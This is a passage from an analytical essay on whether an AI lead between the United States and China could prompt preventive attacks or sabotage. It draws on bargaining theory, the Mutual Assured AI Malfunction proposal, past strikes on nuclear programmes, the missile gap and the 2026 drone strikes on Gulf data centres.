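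An advantage in striking first has a similar effect, because a state that holds back lets its opponent strike first. If each side wins 60% of the time when it attacks first and 40% when the other does, that 20-point difference is enough to cause war if fighting destroys a tenth of the stakes. Deployed hacking tools that worked best in a surprise attack could make both sides more nervous in a crisis, even if neither expected its reserves to grow.

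The condition is hard to meet in practice. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. AI would meet the condition only if it changed military or economic power much faster than ordinary growth does. A steady lead of about seven months in models would not meet it if the lead changed nothing else.

### Comparing the gain from an attack with its costs

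For a particular decision, an assessor can use a rougher comparison. An attack looks worthwhile if

chance of success × loss averted > cost of attacking + expected cost of retaliation.

The loss averted is the harm the attacker expects if it does nothing, minus the harm it still expects after a successful attack. The expected damage from retaliation is the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage it would do. The values below are invented, on a scale where 100 is everything the attacker has at stake short of nuclear war.

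| | Fielded lead | Growing reserve | Reserve about to be converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Loss averted | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Expected gain | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of attacking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of retaliation | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Net result | −28 | −10 | +5 |

Attacking a fielded lead achieves little because its owner has already copied the model to many places. Destroying chips reduces the number of copies running, but the owner keeps the model and can use it to retaliate. A growing reserve is easier to damage, but its owner has years to replace what it loses. The rival also has years to catch up, negotiate or discover that it was too pessimistic. Those alternatives disappear when the owner is about to turn the reserve into a decisive system. The stock of chips could be identical in the last two cases, so estimating the risk of an attack requires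 knowing how long the conversion will take as well as how large the reserve is.

The positive result in the last column is easily reversed. If nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 for the attacker on this scale, a 0.5% chance that the attack starts one cancels the gain. If the attacker's leaders believe the loss averted is 80 instead of 40, the net gain rises to 25, and they would accept a risk of up to 2.5%. Small disagreements about AI's eventual power can therefore change the decision, even if everyone agrees on the number of chips.

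The loss averted also depends on what happens after the strike. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. This objection is serious for attacks on chips, because the victim can usually replace them. If an attack delayed the leader by a year, a follower six months behind would come out six months ahead, and the former leader would then have its own reason to attack, whereas a follower three years behind would still be two years behind and would face the same choice again against a better-defended opponent. A short delay is therefore most useful to a close rival, so a small lag in models can make sabotage more attractive.

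### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Two RAND researchers set out the most relevant framework for AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports the four variables in their framework:

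1. what kind of change in relative power the state expects;
2. how well each available form of preventive action would work;
3. what each of these would cost;
4. how inevitable conflict with the rival appears, including excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

In the comparison above, effectiveness determines the chance of success, while the expected shift and the perceived inevitability of conflict together determine the loss averted. The costs are on the other side of the inequality. A state that expects its rival to become much stronger but remain friendly has little to avert, which is one reason an assessor can't infer the risk of attack from a count of chips.

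Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find preventive war more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but applies the comparison to "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war. The change is useful because a government might sabotage a few facilities without intending a war.

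That ordering makes sense because the state about to fall behind, though it seems to have the most to fear, has to act before anyone knows what AGI can do and against a rival that may already be stronger. A state with a monopoly has seen the technology work. It may also be able to use AGI to find targets, penetrate computer systems and limit retaliation, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and reduce its own losses. If its leaders thought a second AGI would end their security, they could have a motive and the means. The target would be the follower's reserves, and the danger would increase as the follower closed the gap.

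The risk of attack depends most on leaders' beliefs about how quickly AI will bring change and how long the advantage of being first will last. According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits from being first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a follower has time to adjust. The long delays in military adoption described earlier therefore reduce the reason to attack, as long as leaders know about them and expect them to continue.

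Other assessments of the likelihood of preventive conflict differ widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the high extreme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their argument on the threat of sabotage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because either could destroy the other even after being attacked.

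Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it attacks to stop its rival from acquiring a capability, before the rival has used that capability against anyone. A nuclear attack is unmistakable but the approach of superintelligence is not, so MAIM needs an agreed way to recognise it.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that China will therefore sabotage the American project. The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. If all three claims are true, the United States won't develop superintelligence alone. But if each claim has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it,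 the prediction has a 34% chance of being right for the reasons given.

IAPS separates this prediction from a recommendation that both countries advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage. A reader could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation too dangerous, or reject the prediction but want governments to make the threat more credible.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats advanced chips much like fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in nuclear bombs. Both are scarce physical inputs that governments can track and withhold. But the amount of fissile material needed to make a bomb stays roughly the same, while better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a task that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years, so a limit on chips that is strict enough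 today would soon be too loose. Chips also have many more ordinary uses than fissile material, so possessing them is weaker evidence of a dangerous project.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war, partly because there is no clear threshold for acting on them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point to the stage at which AI systems carry out AI research largely without people, since progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's control. This is a sensible place to look for a threshold, but automation spreads gradually from one kind of research task to the next. A rival would have to decide how many kinds of task a project could automate before it had gone too far, and then work out from outside how many it had automated.

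The same essay questions whether a state could credibly threaten hundreds of targets. Suppose a training project needs any three of its owner's data centres, and the attacker has an independent 80% chance of disabling each one. If the owner has three, the attacker has to disable just one and has a 99% chance of stopping the project. If the owner has ten, the attacker has to disable at least eight, and its chance falls to 68%. With 20 data centres, it falls to 21%. Spare capacity therefore makes a project harder to stop, which favours the United States because it has far more computing power than China. This makes the threat less mutual than its name suggests.

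Sabotage is even less useful once a trained model exists, because its owner can store copies elsewhere. The attacker might still destroy chips and slow the model's use or its next improvement. MAIM therefore has to work before training is finished, when evidence about the project's purpose is weakest.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of essays for RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller describes three ways a state can avert attacks on its AI projects: protect its facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure and reward its rival. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. The victim might also retaliate against the wrong country, or mistake a technical failure for an attack and start a crisis.

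Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that sabotage could escalate. They propose that states agree in advance on a ladder of responses, from espionage and covert interference to open attacks, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also favour more transparency so that a state doesn't have to assume the worst. These measures would make MAIM less dangerous, but governments that could agree on all of them might also be able to agree on limits that relied less on sabotage.

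Their broader reply is that the alternatives are worse. Patell and Guest quote Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them", which describes the commitment problem. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether a state could deliberately build such trust. It could make public promises that it would suffer for breaking, or change its institutions so that using AI to threaten another country's survival became harder.

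Such promises are hard to trust because a state that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about a penalty that seems large today, and because its leaders or their aims might change. Patell and Guest concede that restraint would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and hostility. But even a partly believable promise can remove much of the reason to attack, because a real rival would be uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would gain one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy its adversaries. If the rival gives the first a 50% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance given those before it, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If American promises reduce the last probability to 20%, the total falls to 5%.

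Supporters of resilience disagree with MAIM on whether AI projects should be vulnerable. Burdette and Demelash, in the passages Clark quotes, recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, and RAND has since published a strategy, AGI Rideout, that also relies on a more resilient AI industry. Both proposals would deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed. If MAIM is right, though, vulnerability keeps each side from racing for dominance, and these defences would remove that restraint. The choice depends on whether a bid for dominance or a mistaken attack is the greater danger. Resilience seems the safer policy for now, because nobody has a reliable test for when such a bid has begun.

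### What nuclear weapons leave of an AI lead

In a 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues' volume, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed opponent. Nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so an advantage in conventional forces doesn't remove the danger. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

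He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The outcome then depends heavily on which side cares more. AI might greatly strengthen a country's economy and army without making its government willing to lose a city over another country's vital interests.

To escape this situation, a state would need either an attack that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence. If the opponent has 100 nuclear weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. The real task would be harder because the opponent can move, hide and imitate its weapons, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation. The opponent could also choose its movements at random, which no AI system could predict,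 however intelligent. Missile defence has similar problems because the opponent can add missiles or decoys, or deliver weapons in other ways.

Fearon's argument affects both sides of Powell's condition. It limits Δ, because an AI lead can't raise the chance of conquering a nuclear power by much, and it raises d, because a war could destroy most of what the states are fighting over. Under the simple formula, a preventive war that destroyed half the stakes could never be worthwhile. This is the strongest reason to expect that neither a fielded lead nor a growing reserve will cause a full-scale war between the United States and China.

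Nuclear deterrence is a weaker reason to rule out smaller attacks, because a government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a damaged data centre, and both sides know it. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a state seize or defend territory of less than vital importance, and that better targeting could matter early in a war over Taiwan. AI might reduce the damage a state expected from retaliation but not eliminate it, and the opponent would then spend more on its nuclear forces. He considers a premeditated nuclear first strike unlikely and is more concerned about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

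Leaders also have to believe the argument. Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from the technology, regardless of what it can do. Miles Brundage expects AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and warns that a state might strike if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Even if Fearon is right about the engineering, the argument may not reassure a government that has a few months to decide and cannot inspect the rival's system.

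### What rivals can see

A government can photograph a rival's data centre, but the photographs won't show what an unreleased model can do. Epoch AI was able to track Huawei's site at Horinger by observing its cooling equipment, and an intelligence agency could presumably learn more. But the chips might be training a new model, serving customers or running an advertising system. Brundage doubts that signals visible from outside will be enough to show whether computing power is for civilian or military use.

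For this reason, visible reserves can cause fear even when they predict capability poorly. A Chinese official who judged by the 16-to-1 ratio of computing power would expect a larger American lead than one who compared models. An American official who judged by China's power stations would overestimate China. The computing ratio might still be a better guide to the future lead than present models are, since a large stock of chips could produce a much larger lead after research became automated.

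How much should a new data centre change a rival's mind? Suppose the rival initially gives a 10% chance that the other side is making a bid for dominance. If it is, it will build a data centre of this size with 90% probability. If it isn't, ordinary commercial demand will lead companies to build one with 45% probability. After seeing the building, the rival should raise its estimate to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.45) = 18%.

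The evidence makes the suspicion nearly twice as likely to be right, but the explanation is still commercial four times out of five. As ordinary demand for AI grows, data centres become even weaker evidence of a government's intentions.

Debs and Monteiro examine the effect of such uncertainty in *Known Unknowns* (2014), treating a change in power as the result of a decision to invest in military strength. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the investment is hidden, a state may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence of arming. The more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is that the state attacked was not arming.

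AI falls between these two cases. Rivals can see much of the investment in chips and buildings, but they may not see the decision to use them for a dangerous project. MAIM works best if the whole process is visible, because a state can then threaten sabotage and rarely have to carry it out. If that decision is hidden, a state is more likely to sabotage a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

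Sarah Kreps, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, considers the ambiguous period before AGI more dangerous than AGI's arrival. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises and were unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks faster development could improve stability if governments could observe enough of each other's progress, for instance through published test results and measures of computing power.

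Kreps's argument relies much more on transparency than on speed. A faster race shortens the period of ambiguity, but it also means that power shifts over less time. In the earlier example, a 30-point rise within one year gave the declining state a reason to fight, while the same rise over ten years did not. Unless rivals could check what the new systems did, they would have less time to correct their mistakes. She acknowledges that a state that disclosed its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival did not.

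Uncertainty can increase or reduce the pressure to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty could make preventive pressures especially powerful, but that leaders might also avoid great risks while the size and timing of the danger are unclear. Suppose a rival's project has a one-in-four chance of causing a loss of 80 and otherwise causes none. A leader who weighs the probabilities expects a loss of 20, while one who plans for the worst case acts on 80. If an attack had a 50% chance of preventing the loss but would itself cause the attacker a total loss of 15, only the second leader would attack.

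More information about capability can change behaviour even if nobody is considering an attack. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, examines how contestants' knowledge of each other affects the risks they take. Suppose skipping safety tests would save a developer three months. If both sides know that the follower is a year behind, skipping the tests can't change who finishes first, so neither gains much by it. If they learn that the gap is only two months, skipping them could decide the race.

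Proof that the follower is a year behind could make the leader more careful with its own systems, but it could also make the follower more willing to attack them. The follower might conclude that it would lose the race whatever it did. If it also thought that losing would be intolerable and that the leader couldn't make a believable promise, it would have more reason to consider sabotage.

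## What past attacks show about each measure

Nuclear weapons programmes offer the best historical test of whether rivals attack reserves or fielded weapons, because outsiders can tell the reserves (reactors, enrichment plants and uranium) from the finished bombs. Since 1941 states have struck the nuclear facilities of countries without a bomb more than a dozen times, but almost never those of a country that had one. Most of these attacks happened during wars that had begun for other reasons. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 fit that pattern better than they fit the theory of preventive attack.

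### Which nuclear programmes came under attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. In their statistical tests, this was more likely if the two states had fought each other before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign-policy interests diverged. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

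Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate the effect of earlier fighting at 2.845 on their model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. In their data, earlier fighting goes with a higher risk, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Another team reproduced the figure in 2020 from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but adds no new cases.

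The finding about retaliation is hard to reconcile with leaders' own accounts of their decisions. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it expected the military costs to be too high. India decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because officials feared condemnation. In 2007 George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the mission would be easy. Part of the explanation may be that the statistical study counts serious plans as well as actual strikes, so it includes governments that planned an attack but dropped it because of the costs. Those costs therefore deserve more weight in forecasts of an actual attack than the statistical result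 suggests.

Wartime strikes are also weaker evidence about preventive motives than their number suggests. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, but as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007. They presumably treat the American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as part of the conflict left over from the Gulf War. Two cases are weak evidence for any general rule.

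In the same article, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had no history of open war and Iran had spread its facilities over many sites. Israel and the United States bombed those facilities in June 2025. By then Iran and Israel had fired on each other directly twice, in April and October 2024, so the first of those reasons no longer held. The attack is fairly consistent with their theory, but the theory would have given a planner in 2012 little help, because the open fighting began only 14 months before the attack.

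### Programmes with and without a bomb

Every target in the statistical study lacked nuclear weapons, so the study can't compare the risk to reserves with the risk to fielded weapons. Fuhrmann's survey also covers armed targets, and it records only one attack on them. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, during the Gulf War, and they landed nowhere near it. Other attacks were proposed but never carried out. Some members of the American elite called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities during their border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first test. Libya looked for partners to raid Dimona after 1981 and found none.

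This comparison favours the view that reserves attract attack and fielded weapons discourage it. The comparison is imperfect, because few states have had nuclear weapons and most of those were powerful enough to deter attack anyway. But the mechanism is plausible, because a bomb lets its owner punish an attacker. A rival that wants to use force therefore has a deadline, and the pressure to attack is greatest shortly before the reserves become a weapon.

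Reserves might also deter on their own. Political scientists use the term "nuclear latency" for the ability to build a bomb without having built one. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and that whether it did so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* uses the case to introduce three ways latency could deter. A state can threaten to build a bomb if provoked, an attacker may fear a delayed nuclear reply, or the attacker may suspect that the state might already have a bomb.

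Deterrence also requires a promise, according to the same chapter. A threat to arm if attacked works only if the rival believes that the state will *not* arm if left alone. Being closer to a bomb strengthens the threat but can make the promise harder to believe. A state three years from a bomb can promise restraint believably, but an attacker could win the war before the bomb was ready. A rival may doubt the same promise from a state three weeks away, even though that state's threat is strong.

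The statistical evidence on latency is divided. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compiled a dataset of the world's enrichment and reprocessing plants, which make the material for bombs, from 1939 to 2012. Their preliminary analysis suggested that states with such plants were less often the targets of military disputes. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, found that latent states enjoyed few of the benefits that nuclear weapons bring. States often build these plants because they already have dangerous enemies, so it is hard to separate the effect of the plants from that of the enemies. The safest conclusion is that large reserves do not reliably protect their owner.

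### What attackers measured in four cases

Four well-known decisions show what governments looked at when they considered an attack.

| Decision | What the potential attacker measured | What the target had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, early 1960s | Progress towards a first nuclear test | No bomb | No attack; China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Bombs that one reactor might later supply | No bomb, and not close to one | Israel destroyed the reactor |
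| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Suspected chemical and biological weapons and a revived nuclear programme | No stockpiles and no active nuclear programme | Invasion |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, June 2025 | Enriched uranium and the time needed to turn it into bombs | No bomb | Israel and the United States bombed the main sites |

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 on a forecast that Iraq would eventually build nuclear weapons. France had supplied the civilian reactor under international safeguards, and Iraq wasn't about to build a weapon, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein "would have produced his three, four, five bombs" if Israel had stood by. The reactor was an attractive target because most of Iraq's nuclear programme depended on it. Syria had also concentrated its programme in one place when Israel attacked in 2007.

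The Iraqi case in 2003 shows how much a forecast can depend on a single unknown stock, here the material for a nuclear weapon. In October 2002, American intelligence judged that Iraq could make a weapon within several months to a year if it obtained the material from abroad, but probably not until 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own. The belief that Iraq already had chemical and biological weapons added to the alarm. After the invasion, inspectors found neither the stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. The United States had overestimated both Iraq's fielded weapons and its reserves, and Iraq could not easily prove that it had neither.

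In 2025 the attackers knew the size of the stock much better. International inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By their rule of thumb of roughly 42 kilograms a bomb, that was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The inspectors couldn't measure whether Iran meant to build them, and American intelligence officials had said in March that it was not doing so. Israel and the United States agreed fairly closely with everyone else about the reserves, but they acted on a judgement about the conversion time and what Iran would do with a bomb. For months after the strikes, inspectors could not verify what had become of the uranium. Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again in February 2026. The nuclear programme was not their only reason, but the sequence fits the earlier argument that a country whose attack only delays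 a rival will face the same choice again.

China's nuclear programme is the most useful counterexample. It showed all the main warning signs in Fuhrmann and Kreps's study: the United States and China had fought in Korea, China was highly autocratic, and President Kennedy feared that it would behave more aggressively with a bomb. Kennedy's officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, but the United States let China test. The expected consequences of attacking such a large country seem to have outweighed the fear. A government can therefore see a rival's reserves growing, believe that they will soon become a weapon, and still decide not to attack.

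Attackers also had to consider how many sites they would need to destroy. The Allies thought Germany's whole programme depended on a heavy-water plant in Norway, but dropping hundreds of bombs on it in November 1943 delayed production by only a few months. In 1991 the United States missed some Iraqi facilities because it didn't know they existed. An assessor of an AI project should likewise ask how many sites hold the chips and whether the rival knows where they are.

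### How production potential became a missile gap

The American scare over Soviet missiles from 1957 to 1961 is a clear case of a government mistaking a rival's reserves for fielded weapons. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American analysts had good evidence that it could build intercontinental missiles, but much less evidence of how many it had built. In an intelligence estimate of August 1958, they judged that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 of these missiles in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

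Politicians and journalists turned that estimate of what Soviet industry could do into a missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had about four operational launchers, and the United States had been ahead.

The Soviet Union had the factories, but its government chose not to build missiles as fast as it could. Its first missile was huge and slow to prepare for launch, so the government preferred to wait for better designs. The analysts' figure depended on the hidden assumption that the factories would be used to the full. A forecast of AI capability based on chips makes the same assumption if it assigns all of them to one frontier training run.

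The error led the United States to build more missiles, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to catch up, but it did not lead to an attack. Overestimating a rival's reserves may therefore be more likely to start a costly build-up than a war, at least when the rival has nuclear weapons.

### Predicting who wins and who attacks

Political scientists have spent decades testing whether a country's resources predict the outcomes of conflicts. Their standard measure is the capability ratio,

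capability ratio = A's capability / (A's capability + B's capability).

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the ratio of two countries' military capabilities is barely better than random guessing at predicting how disputes between them end. The ratio measures each country's capability as its average share of the world total for six things: population, urban population, iron and steel, energy use, military spending and military personnel. Most disputes end without a winner, which makes any such prediction difficult. But machine-learning models trained on the same six components predicted outcomes about ten times as well, so combining the components into one ratio had discarded most of the useful information.

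The ratio of computing power has the same form. If the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, its capability ratio is 16/17, or 0.94. Nobody has shown that this number predicts who would win anything, even though it resembles a probability close to 1. An assessor might do better to measure chips, data and electricity separately, since each matters only when it is scarce.

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, gives a reason why totals mislead. A large country also has large costs, because it must feed, govern and protect its population before it can use anything against a rival. He therefore distinguishes gross resources from net resources, which are what remains after those costs. His simple approximation is

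net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person.

Suppose one country has a GDP of 10 and a population of 10, and another has a GDP of 8 and a population of 2. Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by GDP per person, so the first country scores 10 × 1 = 10 and the second scores 8 × 4 = 32, despite its smaller GDP. Accounting for GDP per person helps explain why China lost to Britain in the nineteenth century despite having a bigger economy. Beckley found that net resources predict the winners of wars and disputes better than gross resources do.

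The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing power a developer has left after serving its customers, which for OpenAI in 2025 was only about half of its total.

We could predict the winner perfectly and still not know who will attack. If both sides know that one of them would win easily, the weaker one usually has good reason to give way without a fight. Carroll and Kenkel reanalysed earlier data and found that conflict is most likely when the state that gets the least from existing arrangements has the most power. A measure of capability alone leaves out how much each state gets from those arrangements.

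Attacks are also so rare that even a good indicator would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that in a given year, one state attacks the other in one of every thousand hostile pairs. If an indicator flagged 90% of those pairs and wrongly flagged only 10% of the others, fewer than one in a hundred flagged pairs would involve an attack. No measure of an AI lead comes close to that accuracy, so a government shouldn't treat a large gap in chips as a warning of attack without other evidence.

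### The data centres that Iran hit in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a new round of strikes on Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby drone strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, citing the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability. Several large Emirati banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruption.

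At first it wasn't clear whether anyone had aimed at the data centres. According to NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare*, Amazon did not say whose drones had hit them. Tom's Hardware's early report, *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), could not confirm whether Iran had targeted the sites deliberately. ETV Bharat's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) notes that stray weapons were also landing in Gulf cities at the time.

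Iran's Revolutionary Guards then said they had targeted the site in Bahrain because Amazon runs American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that the United States keeps classified work of this kind in facilities on its own territory, but that contractors' data and non-operational data might have been affected. The Guards' explanation covers only the Bahrain site, which the drones did not hit directly, and not the two Emirati sites. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but the claim comes only from Iran.

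Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and its stated target was the computing that American forces use now. None of this suggests that it was trying to overtake the United States in AI or to stop a training run. The abstract of Clancy and Naugle's paper lists Iran's attacks among the ways to weaken another nation's AI power. That may fairly describe what such attacks can do, but it is not evidence of what Iran wanted. The case resembles Iraq's raids on Bushehr in the 1980s, when one side in a war struck a valuable facility along with many other targets.

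The effects on reserves were nevertheless large, and other governments will have noticed them. In mid-September the damaged sites were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for finishing the repairs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, taking a fifth of its capacity, but had still not signed a lease. The war may not be the only reason for the delay, but if it is the main one, a few cheap drones postponed about a gigawatt of future computing power at a site they did not hit.

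The strikes also showed that spare sites may not protect a project if they are close together. Amazon divides its Emirati region into three zones with separate power, cooling and networks so that the region can survive the loss of one, but the drones disabled two. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of disabling each of two sites. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of losing both is 25%, but if both sites rely on the same air defences and these either work or fail, it is 50%. Sites in different countries, or at least far apart, are a better safeguard than separate buildings in one region.

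### Beliefs in exercises and models

No state is known to have attacked another to stop it from building advanced AI, so the remaining evidence comes from exercises and theory. RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the apparent development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the recommendations depended on how much time participants thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they understood AGI to be. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

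This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's argument that beliefs about the first-mover advantage drive the risk of attack. Participants in the same scenario had the same facts but drew different conclusions, so better measurement of the lead would not have removed the disagreement. But the exercise is weak evidence about real decisions, because participants faced no consequences for being wrong and an aggressive response does not necessarily mean an attack.

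*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of mathematical games. When Root adds risks that both sides share, such as misuse or loss of control over AI systems, cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible. Such a model can show which beliefs would make cooperation sensible, but not that any government holds them.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

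The attacks on Osirak and al-Kibar are poor guides to what the United States and China would do, because neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. The closer precedents are the plans that the Soviet Union and the United States made against nuclear-armed rivals and never carried out. If those are the right comparison, the risk of open attack is probably lower than the full list of strikes on nuclear programmes suggests.

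The computer worm Stuxnet, which reporters have attributed to the United States and Israel, covertly sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, damaging about a thousand centrifuges. It is closer to what MAIM describes than any air raid, but it falls outside the years that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied statistically. We therefore can't use a study of bombing to estimate how often states would sabotage each other's AI projects.

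AI may also have no equivalent of the deadline that a first nuclear bomb creates. One working bomb can destroy a city, so a rival that wants to attack has to do so before the bomb is finished. A newly trained model does not by itself protect its owner in this way. The owner may need months to turn it into hacking tools or weapons, and a rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten retaliation throughout that time. This reduces the pressure to strike before a particular training run ends, but the danger of an attack may continue after it ends.

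Nuclear programmes also had fewer targets, and each more clearly belonged to one country. The chips that an American company uses may be in the Gulf, in a building that also serves local banks, so attacking them would harm countries outside the dispute. That could discourage an attacker that wants to keep those countries neutral. On the other hand, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations but has no similar rule for data centres, and bombing a data centre releases no radiation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the superpowers' nuclear rivalry, in which forces that could survive an attack made attacking less attractive. Their advice to make the AI industry more resilient avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require a rival to recognise when AI becomes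 dangerous.

The evidence on autocracies is even harder to apply to AI. All the unarmed states in Fuhrmann's survey whose facilities were attacked were non-democracies, which he attributes to the attackers' fear that autocrats would use a bomb recklessly. In AI, the leading state, the United States, is a democracy, and its main rival, China, is not. Chinese leaders may find American elections and courts much less reassuring than American leaders found those of Britain or France when those countries built the bomb.

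## Coercion and theft short of attack

The United States and China have not attacked each other's data centres, but each has restricted supplies that the other needs, and American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. A gap in reserves could explain why the side with more chips tries to keep them from the other, and a gap in deployed capability could explain why the side with weaker models would copy stronger ones. But neither gap explains why governments increase the pressure in one month and ease it in another, or how China, with far fewer chips, has won concessions of its own.

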